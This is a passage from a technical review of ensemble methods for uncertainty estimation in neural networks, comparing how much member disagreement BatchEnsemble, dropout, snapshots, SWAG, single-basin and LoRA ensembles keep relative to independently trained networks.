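Turkoglu and colleagues also trained networks to recognize the eye disease glaucoma and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify retinal images from a different collection. With 16 members, FiLM-Ensemble assigned higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the deep ensemble, 75.0% for BatchEnsemble and 68.4% for a single network. They did not report disagreement on the unfamiliar images, but the result shows that a network with shared weights can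 match a full ensemble on a practical detection test.

The gain ρ in FiLM-Ensemble controls how far apart the members start. In a layer with $D$ features, the members' scales and shifts start at values drawn uniformly from the range $\pm\rho\sqrt{3/D}$. As ρ approaches zero, all members start from the same values and the ensemble collapses to a single model. Larger values make the members more diverse. On a genetics dataset, raising ρ improved calibration considerably and reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percentage points.

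### Why the results differ

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolution caused the poor results on images, because a convolutional network already reuses each filter across the whole picture. The filter-by-filter variant supports this a little, since richer changes to the filters increased disagreement. But convolution cannot be the whole explanation, because BatchEnsemble also failed on MNIST without convolutions, as Blørstad and colleagues acknowledge, and it succeeded on industrial parts with convolutions.

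Scale does not explain well why Zamyatin and colleagues got different results from the original ones. They attribute most of the difference to it because Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for up to 375 epochs. But the networks that kept their disagreement on industrial parts and small tables were far smaller than a ResNet-18. Training length is no better an explanation, because the LeNet-5 took only about 3,000 training steps in its 300 epochs (5,100 images in batches of 512), while the ResNet-18 took about 29,000 steps in 75 epochs and lost nearly all of its disagreement.

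The amount of training data fits more of the evidence. Wen and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 closed when they removed half of the data. On tabular data, BatchEnsemble had much less disagreement than the deep ensemble on the two largest datasets, Adult and California housing, and at least as much on the three smaller ones. The industrial parts dataset was also small. The five tabular datasets differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence because Wen and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the task the same. If the rule holds, BatchEnsemble keeps disagreement best on small datasets, where a full ensemble also takes the least compute to train.

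The starting values of the scales probably also contributed to the extreme loss of disagreement in the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues. Data alone would not explain it, because Havasi and colleagues also trained on all of CIFAR-10, and their BatchEnsemble kept nearly half of a full ensemble's disagreement rate. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the scales from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas the original study, the tabular study and the industrial study all used random signs. With the bell curve, the starting weights of two members have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/1.25², or 0.64, compared with about zero for random signs.

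Similar members would also be easier for training to merge. The shared matrix receives the sum of all members' gradients, each multiplied by that member's scales:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{i}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W_i}\circ\left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right)$$

When the scales are all close to 1, the members' updates move the shared weights in much the same direction, and the shared weights can fit the data for all of them. Gillis and Trappenberg explain the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results this way, saying that the shared gradient overwhelms the small changes specific to each member. With random signs, the members compute different functions from the start, and an update that helps one may hurt another.

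FiLM-Ensemble supports this account, because its scales start with random signs and its diversity depends on how widely they spread. However, none of these studies changed only the starting values of a BatchEnsemble and measured disagreement on shifted data. Retraining the same ResNet-18 with random signs would take little compute and would show how much of the loss of disagreement comes from sharing weights and how much from starting the members too close together.

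## Dropout samples and snapshots from one training run

BatchEnsemble and MIMO need modified layers and a training procedure designed for them. Two older families of methods get an ensemble from one ordinary training run. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units in a trained network and treats each resulting subnetwork as a member. Snapshot methods save versions of a network at different points in its training. With both, the members usually disagree less than separately trained networks do. The common explanation is that the members all lie in one loss basin, but the evidence is mixed.

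### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the program sets a random selection of units to zero, so the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. At test time, all units normally stay on. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on at test time. The program runs the same input through the network *T* times, with a new random selection each time, then averages the outputs and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. This requires no change to training, and the passes can run in parallel.

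Gal and Ghahramani also gave the method a Bayesian justification. Random dropping turns one set of weights into a probability distribution over many sets. They show that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) approximately minimizes the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model of functions. On this view, each pass is a draw from an approximate posterior, so the spread between passes should reflect what the data leave open. For a network that predicts a single number, the estimated variance is

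$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^{2}$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the output of pass *t* and 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. The other two terms together are the variance between passes, which corresponds to disagreement between members.

Dropout usually doesn't keep the same ensemble members from one input to the next. The program draws a new selection of units for each pass on every input, so the third pass on one image is unrelated to the third pass on the next. To follow one member across inputs, a user has to store its selection of units and reuse it.

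### Why more data may not reduce the spread

A single linear layer shows what determines the variance between passes. Let the layer have inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if input *j* stays on and 0 if it does not. Each input stays on with probability *p*. (Many other papers use *p* for the probability of dropping a unit.) The output is the sum of $z_jw_jx_j$. Each $z_j$ has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances of independent terms add up, so

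$$\mathbb{E}[y]=p\sum_j w_jx_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]=p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

The number of training examples does not appear in this variance, so with a fixed dropout rate the variance need not fall as data accumulate, as uncertainty from a lack of data should. Osband, who led the work on *Epistemic Neural Networks*, raised this as an objection to dropout.

Suppose a layer has one input, which always equals 1, and must predict measurements with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With *p* = 0.9 and no weight decay, the weight with the lowest expected squared error is about 1, however many measurements there are. The output is then about 1 in nine passes out of ten and 0 in the other, which gives a variance of about 0.09. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior variance of the mean would be 0.1 after ten measurements and 0.00001 after 100,000. Dropout's variance is close to the Bayesian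 one at ten measurements only by coincidence, because it doesn't depend on the number of measurements.

The variance depends instead on how the weights spread the signal over the layer's inputs. If the layer had 100 identical inputs, the best weights would spread it evenly, and the variance would fall to about 0.001 with the same data.

Dropout can also show too little uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. If a feature is zero in every training example, the data don't affect its weight, and weight decay shrinks the weight toward zero. Dropout samples would then barely differ on an input with only that feature, though a Bayesian posterior would be most uncertain there.

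In deep networks, the spread often grows away from the data, but the formula suggests that this is because the variance rises with the square of the values that reach a layer, which has little to do with missing data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them extrapolate. A network with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit, gave an absurd prediction far from the data, but its spread was wide enough to serve as a warning. For a network with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, they drew the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see.

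One reply to Osband is to choose the dropout rate using the data. A user can try several rates, keep the one with the best log loss on held-out examples, and repeat the search when more data arrive. Concrete dropout learns the rates during training. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an extension of Monte Carlo dropout.

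A learned dropout rate can respond to the amount of data because the Bayesian objective sums the fit over all *N* examples but counts the divergence from the prior only once. In the linear case, the expected squared error on each example is the squared error of the average output plus the dropout variance. The total error added by the noise therefore grows with *N*, and the best dropout rate falls. This largely answers the objection about accumulating data, but it does not solve the problem of unfamiliar features, because changing the rate for a whole layer cannot restore variance where the weights are zero.

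Gal and Ghahramani's theory does include *N* in one other place, the formula for the noise:

$$\tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay and *l* is a property of the prior. 1/τ adds the same amount to the variance for every input, so it doesn't help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If λ stays fixed, 1/τ even grows with more data.

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces dropout's random choice of units with a small, fixed set of masks, each selecting which units to keep, and runs the network once per mask. Masks with no units in common would split the network into separate members, much as Packed-Ensembles do, while a very large number of overlapping masks would amount to ordinary dropout. Settings in between produce members that share some units but are partly independent. Each mask defines the same member on every input,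 whereas ordinary dropout has no fixed members. The paper reports uncertainty estimates as reliable as a deep ensemble's with far fewer computing resources, but this is only indirect evidence that the members disagree.

### Snapshots from a cyclical learning rate

Members made by dropout are incomplete versions of one network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, collect complete networks instead, by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ordinary training lowers the rate once, over the whole run. Huang and colleagues divide a run of *T* steps into *M* cycles and set the rate at step *t* to

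$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}+1\right)$$

The learning rate starts each cycle at α₀ and falls almost to zero, so the network settles into a region of low loss. The program saves the weights there and returns the rate to α₀, and the large steps push the network out of that region. Training a 100-layer DenseNet for 300 epochs, in six cycles of 50, produced six saved networks with the computation needed to train one.

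On CIFAR-100, this ensemble had an error rate of 17.41%, compared with 19.25% for a single network. Huang and colleagues ran two controls with the same training budget. Saving six networks at equal intervals during ordinary training gave 19.30%, so saving checkpoints without the cycles did not help. Starting each cycle from new random weights gave 18.38%. Those networks were independent but had only 50 epochs each, which is too few for such a large model. When Huang and colleagues varied the budget for a smaller DenseNet, the networks with new starting weights did much worse than snapshots on small budgets but better on large ones.

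To measure diversity, Huang and colleagues computed the correlation between the snapshots' predicted probabilities, which was lower with the learning-rate cycles than without them. They did not compare the snapshots with independently trained networks on this measure, so the result doesn't show how much of a full ensemble's disagreement the snapshots kept. A snapshot ensemble of the smaller DenseNet was about as accurate as an ensemble of two independent networks.

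Thuy and Benoit describe a trade-off in which snapshots become more accurate but also more alike as training proceeds. This may explain why, in their test with unfamiliar machine parts, the snapshot ensemble's uncertainty rose mainly because its individual members became less sure.

### Smaller steps around one solution

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found reasons to doubt the assumption behind snapshot ensembles that a network has to travel far to find a different solution. When they moved in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained networks, the error on CIFAR-10 rose to as much as 90% halfway along, which is no better than guessing. But they also found a path with a single bend along which the error barely changed. On CIFAR-100, ensembling the starting network with one about 40% of the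 way along such a path worked as well as ensembling it with the network at the far end.

Their method, fast geometric ensembling, uses this without computing any paths. It trains a network normally for about 80% of the budget. It then runs short cycles of two to four epochs in which the learning rate falls and rises linearly, and saves the weights each time the rate reaches its minimum. For one network, successive saves were about 7 apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshot ensembles.

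Garipov and colleagues also found that two members of a fast geometric ensemble, both taken from one training run, gave different labels on 14.57% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks. The ensemble thus kept 73% of the independent networks' disagreement rate, even though its members were slightly less accurate (78.0% against 78.5%), which would tend to make them disagree more.

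Accuracy was good despite this loss of disagreement. With the training budget of three networks, fast geometric ensembling reached an error rate of 18.21%, compared with 18.59% for three independent networks. It used six members from each of three runs, so the larger number of members compensated for their similarity.

SWAG, the method of Maddox and colleagues, replaces saved networks with a probability distribution. After initial training, the network continues at a constant learning rate high enough to keep its weights moving around a solution. The program records the average of the weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$, and the variance of each weight. It also records how the weights deviated from their running average in each of the last *K* epochs. A new member is then

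$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$ contains the variances, the columns of $\hat D$ are the recorded deviations, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. The term with $z_1$ changes every weight independently. The term with $z_2$ moves all the weights together in directions that training itself took.

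SWAG can produce any number of members this way, but they all surround one solution. Maddox and colleagues present the distribution as an approximation to the posterior within a single basin. SWAG did well in their tests of calibration and of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it could do well in both even if its members disagreed little.

### How different the predictions are

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions directly. They started from one trained network and produced others by applying dropout, moving in random directions in weight space, and sampling from two normal distributions fitted to the recent weights. One distribution varied each weight independently and the other varied the weights together, as the two random terms in SWAG do. Fort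 et al. also compared checkpoints from one run and networks with separate random starting weights.

Like Wen and colleagues, Fort and colleagues allow for mistakes by dividing the disagreement rate *d* by the error rate of the sampled network, whose accuracy is *a*:

$$\text{diversity}=\frac{d}{1-a}$$

They also work out what the extremes would look like for *C* classes and an original network of accuracy *a*\*. If two networks were each right on 90% of images from ten classes and made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 18.9%, a score of 1.89. At the other extreme, the sampled network copies the original's labels and changes some at random. Its disagreement rate is

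$$d=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

If such changes cut accuracy from 90% to 85%, the two networks would disagree on 5.6% of images, a score of 0.375, because of random damage rather than a new way of solving the task. The correction makes little difference for Garipov and colleagues' networks. With it, independent networks score 0.93 and fast geometric ensembling scores 0.66, so the ratio between them is about the same as before.

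At similar accuracy, networks trained from separate starting weights made more diverse predictions than any of the samples around one solution. The samples could move far in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original solution, and they gained diversity largely by losing accuracy. The gap in diversity was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues then took a medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They drew five members by each method and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among them. Like Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, they report a sum over members, so only the ratios can be compared with mutual information from other studies.

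| Source of members | Divergence on house numbers | Share of the full ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Separate starting weights | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Normal distribution, weights varied together | 0.087 | 23% |
| Normal distribution, weights varied independently | 0.034 | 9% |

Models trained from separate starts also had the highest divergence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and their lead was larger than on ordinary images. Members from one run therefore disagree less to begin with, and their disagreement also grows less when the images are corrupted. Zamyatin and colleagues' results for dropout fit this pattern, since dropout kept a smaller share of the full ensemble's disagreement on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

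The checkpoints in the table came from ordinary training, so they may understate the diversity that cycles can produce. Fort and colleagues tested cycles with a method that also adds random noise to the training steps. They ran three cycles of 50 epochs on both CIFAR datasets and found that networks from different cycles of the same run were fairly diverse, but networks started separately were significantly more diverse.

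### How many independent networks each method is worth

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, score an ensemble by its *deep ensemble equivalent*, the size of the smallest set of independently trained networks that does at least as well on log loss, with interpolation between whole numbers. They first rescale every method's confidence so that a method that is merely overconfident doesn't look worse than it is. If a method with 100 members scores 5, five separately trained networks could replace it.

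The table gives the scores on CIFAR-100 for two types of network, VGG-16 and ResNet-110.

| Method | VGG-16, 10 members | VGG-16, 100 members | ResNet-110, 10 members | ResNet-110, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 5.4 | 26.8 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| SWAG | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Dropout | 1.0 | 1.1 | – | – |

Dropout performed hardly better than a single network. Averaging 100 dropout passes of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 lowered the error rate only from 5.86% to 5.79%, while averaging 100 independent networks lowered it from 5.95% to 4.39%. This may be partly because Ashukha and colleagues used dropout only in the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16. But in a wider residual network with dropout throughout, 100 passes still performed only as well as the equivalent of 1.4 independent networks on CIFAR-10.

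Snapshot ensembles kept improving as they grew, whereas SWAG and fast geometric ensembling leveled off at the equivalent of a few separately trained networks. But each snapshot in this comparison took another 40 epochs, so 100 of them took 4,000, much longer than an ordinary training run. Ten VGG-16 networks could be trained in that time, and the snapshot ensemble performed as well as nearly 27. For ResNet-110, the same number of epochs would train about 13 networks, but the ensemble only matched six, so training six separately would have taken less time. On average, the snapshot-based methods needed between a half and a fifth of a deep ensemble's training time on the CIFAR datasets. However, they could take up to 25 times as much computation per prediction, because they need many more members for the same result.

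The score measures performance on familiar images, where an ensemble can do well without containing different functions. In an example from Ashukha and colleagues' own work, averaging one network's predictions over several random crops of each ImageNet photograph came close to matching a deep ensemble with as many networks as crops. All the predictions came from one function, so they gave no evidence that training could have produced a different one.

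Under distribution shift, dropout was also only slightly more accurate than a single network in the 2025 comparison of image transformers on corrupted ImageNet.

### Does staying in one basin cause the loss?

Ashukha et al. and Fort et al. explain such results by loss basins. Separate starting weights lead to separate basins, which contain different functions, while dropout and SWAG explore only one basin. Lion, Noci et al. (2024) tested this explanation in *How Good is a Single Basin?* by building ensembles that stay in one basin.

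They relied on an earlier finding that training runs that split from the same network after an initial period end in the same basin, even if they see the data in different orders. On CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet20 for 40 epochs, made five copies and trained each for another 150 epochs. To check that the copies shared a basin, they averaged the copies' weights in random proportions and compared the averaged network's accuracy with that of the copies. The averaged network should perform about as well as the copies if they share a basin, and poorly if they don't.

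In another version, each copy learned partly from the labels and partly from the predictions of a network in a different basin. Lion and colleagues used this distillation to try to bring the functions of a full ensemble into one basin. As a control, they also trained a deep ensemble with the same distillation loss. The gain in the table is the ensemble's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members.

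| Ensemble of five | Average member | Ensemble | Gain | Effect of averaging the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate basins | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 | −68.2 points |
| Separate basins, distilled | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 | −69.0 points |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 | +0.9 points |
| One basin, distilled | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 | +0.4 points |

Without distillation, confining the networks to one basin halved the gain. More training did not help. When Lion and colleagues kept training one network at a constant learning rate and saved it five times, a full training run's worth of epochs apart, the ensemble of those snapshots reached only 74.95%.

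Distillation closed nearly three-quarters of the accuracy gap between the one-basin ensemble and the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough functional diversity for an ensemble to perform almost as well as one from several basins. But the one-basin ensemble's gain over its average member fell slightly, from 2.39 to 2.23 points, while the members improved by 1.8 points. The ensemble therefore narrowed the gap because its members got better, and these figures show no sign that the members began to correct one another's errors more often.

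Lion and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't simply make networks better, because it barely improved the deep ensemble. Yet it improved that ensemble's members by about the same 1.8 points, while the ensemble's gain over its members fell by a third, from 4.71 to 3.22 points. In one basin, distillation improved the members without reducing the gain in this way, so the different teachers may have replaced some of the diversity that distillation otherwise removes. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the distilled ensembles gained 3.92 points in one basin and 4.64 in separate basins, compared with 4.03 and 7.49 without distillation. Sharing a basin therefore made much less difference with distillation than without it.

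Lion and colleagues also measured diversity directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence among members and the variance of the probability they give to the true class. Both measures fell as the copies split later and became more firmly connected. The basin explanation predicts this, but the result does not establish the cause, because copies that split later have also shared more training. The features they learned together could make their predictions similar, and the shared basin could be a side effect. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the distilled one-basin ensemble was about as robust as the deep ensemble, but Lion and colleagues did not report disagreement on those images.

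They also point out that some basins differ only in how a network numbers its hidden units. Renumbering the units, along with their connections, moves a network to another point in weight space without changing any prediction. If renumbering could bring all members of a deep ensemble into one basin, they would disagree as much as before. Lion and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with an algorithm that matches up similar units. Averaging the weights still lowered accuracy by 41 points, compared with 68 before matching, so the members remained in separate basins. It is not clear whether a better algorithm would succeed.

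*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) also provides evidence against a simple basin explanation. Benton and colleagues started from one trained network and, in a few more epochs, found a many-dimensional region of low loss around it. Ensembles drawn from such regions outperformed deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift, though none of these is a direct measure of disagreement.

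Lion and colleagues suggest that their results look better than those of Fort and colleagues, who explored the surroundings of a finished network, because the copies in the one-basin ensembles split early, with most of their training still to come. Snapshot ensembles fall between the two, since each large rise in the learning rate undoes part of the earlier training. Huang and colleagues found that most of their snapshots were in different basins from the final snapshot, but Lion and colleagues note that the snapshots from later cycles shared a basin with it.

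A shared basin is therefore a reason to suspect that members have become too similar, but not proof. Separate basins do not guarantee diversity, since the graph networks of Vieira and colleagues appeared to reach separate parts of weight space and still computed nearly the same function.

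## Ensembles branched from one pretrained model

Copies of a network that split partway through training disagree less than networks that share no training, and copies of large models usually split very late. A large model first learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text or images, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining takes most of the computation, so developers rarely repeat it and usually release one finished set of weights. To build an ensemble, people fine-tune several copies of those weights on their task. The members therefore share almost all of their training and can differ only through fine-tuning.

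Ensemble members branched from one pretrained model can still disagree. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers from one checkpoint, and the classifiers disagreed on unusual photographs. But those results don't show how much disagreement the shared pretraining removed.

### How a LoRA ensemble works

Storing a complete fine-tuned copy for each member takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix and $x$ its input, member *i* computes

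$$h_i=W_0x+B_iA_ix$$

where $B_i$ is tall and narrow and $A_i$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, *r*, is the rank. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs and a rank of 8, each member trains 16,384 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 for the full matrix. BatchEnsemble multiplies the shared weights by a rank-one pattern, whereas LoRA adds a change to them and can use a higher rank.

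Usually $A_i$ starts at random values and $B_i$ at zero. Their product is then zero, so the adapters initially leave the pretrained model's computation unchanged. The members diverge only during training.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) built 16-member ensembles this way from a vision transformer. They needed about a fourteenth of the parameters and a ninth of the memory at inference that 16 complete copies would, and ran over five times as fast on single images. Training took about as long as it did for the complete copies, because every member must still pass its examples through the whole frozen network.

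### The part of the error that disagreement can show

The most direct measurements of what shared pretraining costs come from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Their measure of disagreement is the *spread*, the average log loss of the members minus the log loss of their pooled prediction. They mostly pool geometrically, which means averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the result so that it sums to 1:

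$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ln q_s(y)\Big)$$

Here *S* is the number of members and *Z* is the rescaling factor. Substituting this into the definition of spread cancels everything except *Z*:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L(q_s)-L(q)=-\mathbb{E}[\ln Z]$$

The spread on an input can therefore be computed from the members' predictions alone, without a label. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), *Z* is 0.6, the spread is 0.511 nats, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. The spread and the mutual information are nearly equal when the members' predictions are similar.

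Even a perfect model of language would have some loss, *E*, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of an average member's loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L(q_s)-E=\rho+\big(L(q)-E\big)$$

Pooling removes the first part, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call visible. The second part, which they call invisible, is the error that remains after pooling. It includes any mistake that all members share because the model is too small to represent the right answer.

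This interpretation equates avoidable loss with epistemic uncertainty, but the two are exactly equal only for calibrated models. The researchers tested the calibration of 45 public models by trying to correct their probabilities after training, and the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

### How spread changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 groups of public language models and in a family of small models they trained themselves. In some groups, the models differed only in their random seeds, while other groups paired models with different training recipes or successive generations of a product. Within each family, spread fell with the number of parameters *N* roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times as large therefore have about 17% to 37% less spread.

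The error that does not show up as disagreement between seeds fell faster than the disagreement itself. For example, in the Delphi family, which has three seeds at each size, spread fell by about half between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte of text. The larger models also trained on more text. The share of avoidable loss that shows up as disagreement rose from 9% to 14% if *E* is at the top of its estimated range, but only from 8% to 9% if it is at the bottom. On either estimate, at least 85% of the largest models' avoidable error would not show up as disagreement between seeds.

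Much of the remaining disagreement was on hard-to-predict tokens, where spread fell slowly as models grew. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models trained from different seeds converge less reliably on rare tokens.

Spread was also generally higher on unfamiliar material (chess games, molecular formulas, folk tunes in text notation and computer-checkable proofs) than on web text. For ordinary text, the researchers estimated the avoidable error in each context by comparing models with a fixed reference model, usually a stronger one. In the larger public models, spread predicted this error better than a single model's entropy did. This is some evidence against extending Abe and colleagues' conclusion about image classifiers to language models, though a reference model only approximates the truth.

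Because spread shrinks slowly, the researchers predict that ensembles will eventually have lower loss than one larger model given the same resources. When this would happen is uncertain. For the Pythia family, with training data and total parameters held equal, a pair should have lower loss than the single model once each member has between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters. Most of the ensembles they tested on ordinary text had higher loss than the larger model.

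### What late branching costs

To measure the effect of shared training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small transformers on educational web text, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They copied each network at four points during training, and each copy then finished training on the same remaining data in a different order. Each copy kept the optimizer's state, and all its weights could change. For comparison, they trained a network of the same size with its own starting weights and its own data order throughout.

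Let *b* be the amount of training before the split and *T* the total. The share of the independent networks' spread that a branched pair lost was approximately

$$1-R\approx0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where *R* is the share that it kept. If the networks share half of their training, *b*/*T* is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power 0.445 is 0.735. Multiplying by 0.857 gives a loss of 63%. If they share nine-tenths, the same calculation gives 0.857 × 0.954, or a loss of 82%.

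The second figure is an extrapolation, since the latest split in the experiment came after 62.5% of training. It may also be too low. The formula gives a loss of 86% at *b*/*T* = 1, but two networks that share all of their training are identical, so the loss there must be 100%. The true curve must therefore rise above the formula somewhere near the end of training, where fine-tuning takes place.

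Because the exponent is below 1, sharing the early part of training removes a disproportionate amount of the spread. Sharing the first eighth removes about a third of the spread and saves a pair only 6% of its computation. Sharing the first half removes nearly two-thirds of the spread and saves a quarter of the computation.

Lion and colleagues' one-basin ensemble offers a rough check of the formula in a different setting. Its members shared 40 of 190 epochs, so the formula predicts a 43% loss of spread. Lion and colleagues found that the accuracy gain halved, which is close to that prediction, but the match may be partly luck because accuracy gain and spread are different quantities.

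### LoRA on a late checkpoint

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then froze the networks at the 62.5% point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. The adapters changed both the attention and feed-forward layers. The table shows each kind of pair's spread on held-out text from the training source, as a share of the independent pair's spread.

| Parameters | Full copies, split at 0.5% | Full copies, split at 12.5% | Full copies, split at 62.5% | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank half the layer width |
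|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 90% | 66% | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| 6.3 million | 95% | 70% | 28% | 12% | 11% |
| 21 million | 94% | 69% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| 50 million | 93% | 68% | 32% | 10% | 14% |
| 170 million | 91% | 69% | 38% | 10% | 18% |

LoRA pairs had between a quarter and a half of the spread of full copies that split at the same point. A higher rank increased the spread in the three larger models but not in the two smaller ones, and even at the highest rank the spread was less than half that of full copies. A higher rank made the individual members better, but two pooled adapters always predicted worse than one fully trained continuation.

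The low rank may not be the whole cause. The adapters used a different optimizer setup from the full copies, with a learning rate chosen on the smallest model and never retuned for the others.

The branching law also rests on small networks, the largest of which had 170 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Each size had only one parent network, one independent partner and one copy per split. In a smaller model excluded from the fit, the copy that split earliest disagreed with its parent slightly more than the independent network did, which gives an idea of the noise. The share of disagreement kept after the latest split rose with network size, from 25% to 38%, so large models may lose less than the law predicts. Both test sets were web text, so the study does not show whether branched copies regain some of their disagreement on chess games or proofs, where independent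 networks disagreed more.

### A reward for disagreement

One could try to restore the lost spread by rewarding it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a late branch both to predict well and to differ from its parent. With the reward at full strength, spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 across four network sizes. But the members' average loss also rose, which canceled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

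In the smallest of the four, spread rose from 0.0075 to 0.0204 bits per byte, about two-thirds of the independent pair's 0.0303. The pooled loss barely moved, from 1.5346 to 1.5340, while the independent pair's was 1.5118. The branch differed more mainly because its own predictions had become worse. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the pooled loss increased at every size. The added disagreement therefore did not improve predictions on familiar text, but these results don't show whether it would be useful as a warning on unfamiliar text.

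### LoRA ensembles that matched or beat full fine-tuning

Mühlematter and colleagues judged LoRA much more favorably. They compared their LoRA ensembles with an "explicit ensemble" of 16 full copies of the same pretrained model, each fine-tuned separately. They ran the comparison on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion photographs.

| Test and method | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, 16 members | Log loss, one network | Log loss, 16 members |
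|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 79.8% | 1.181 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 79.6% | 82.5% | 0.671 | 0.587 |
| Skin lesions, full fine-tuning | 84.1% | 85.8% | 1.138 | 0.536 |
| Skin lesions, LoRA | 83.2% | 88.0% | 0.569 | 0.342 |

The LoRA ensemble was more accurate in both tests, and its calibration error was about a third of the explicit ensemble's. Mühlematter and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity among its members, both in their weights and in the functions they compute.

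The table supports this for the skin lesions. A single LoRA network was slightly worse than a single fully fine-tuned network, yet the LoRA ensemble gained 4.8 points over its single network, while the explicit ensemble gained only 1.7. On CIFAR-100, the LoRA ensemble gained 2.9 points and the explicit ensemble 3.2, so the LoRA ensemble's lead there came from better members.

The log losses lead to a different conclusion. If the single networks are typical members, the drop in log loss from one network to 16 equals the spread under ordinary averaging. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 0.084 for LoRA and 0.436 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA had about a fifth of the disagreement. On skin lesions, the drops were 0.227 and 0.602, so it had about two-fifths. However, the fully fine-tuned networks were very overconfident, and overconfident networks that make different mistakes have a large spread, so some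 of their extra disagreement may be worth losing.

LoRA ensembles don't always improve accuracy, as the comparison of image transformers on corrupted ImageNet showed.

### Learning-rate cycles and images of crops

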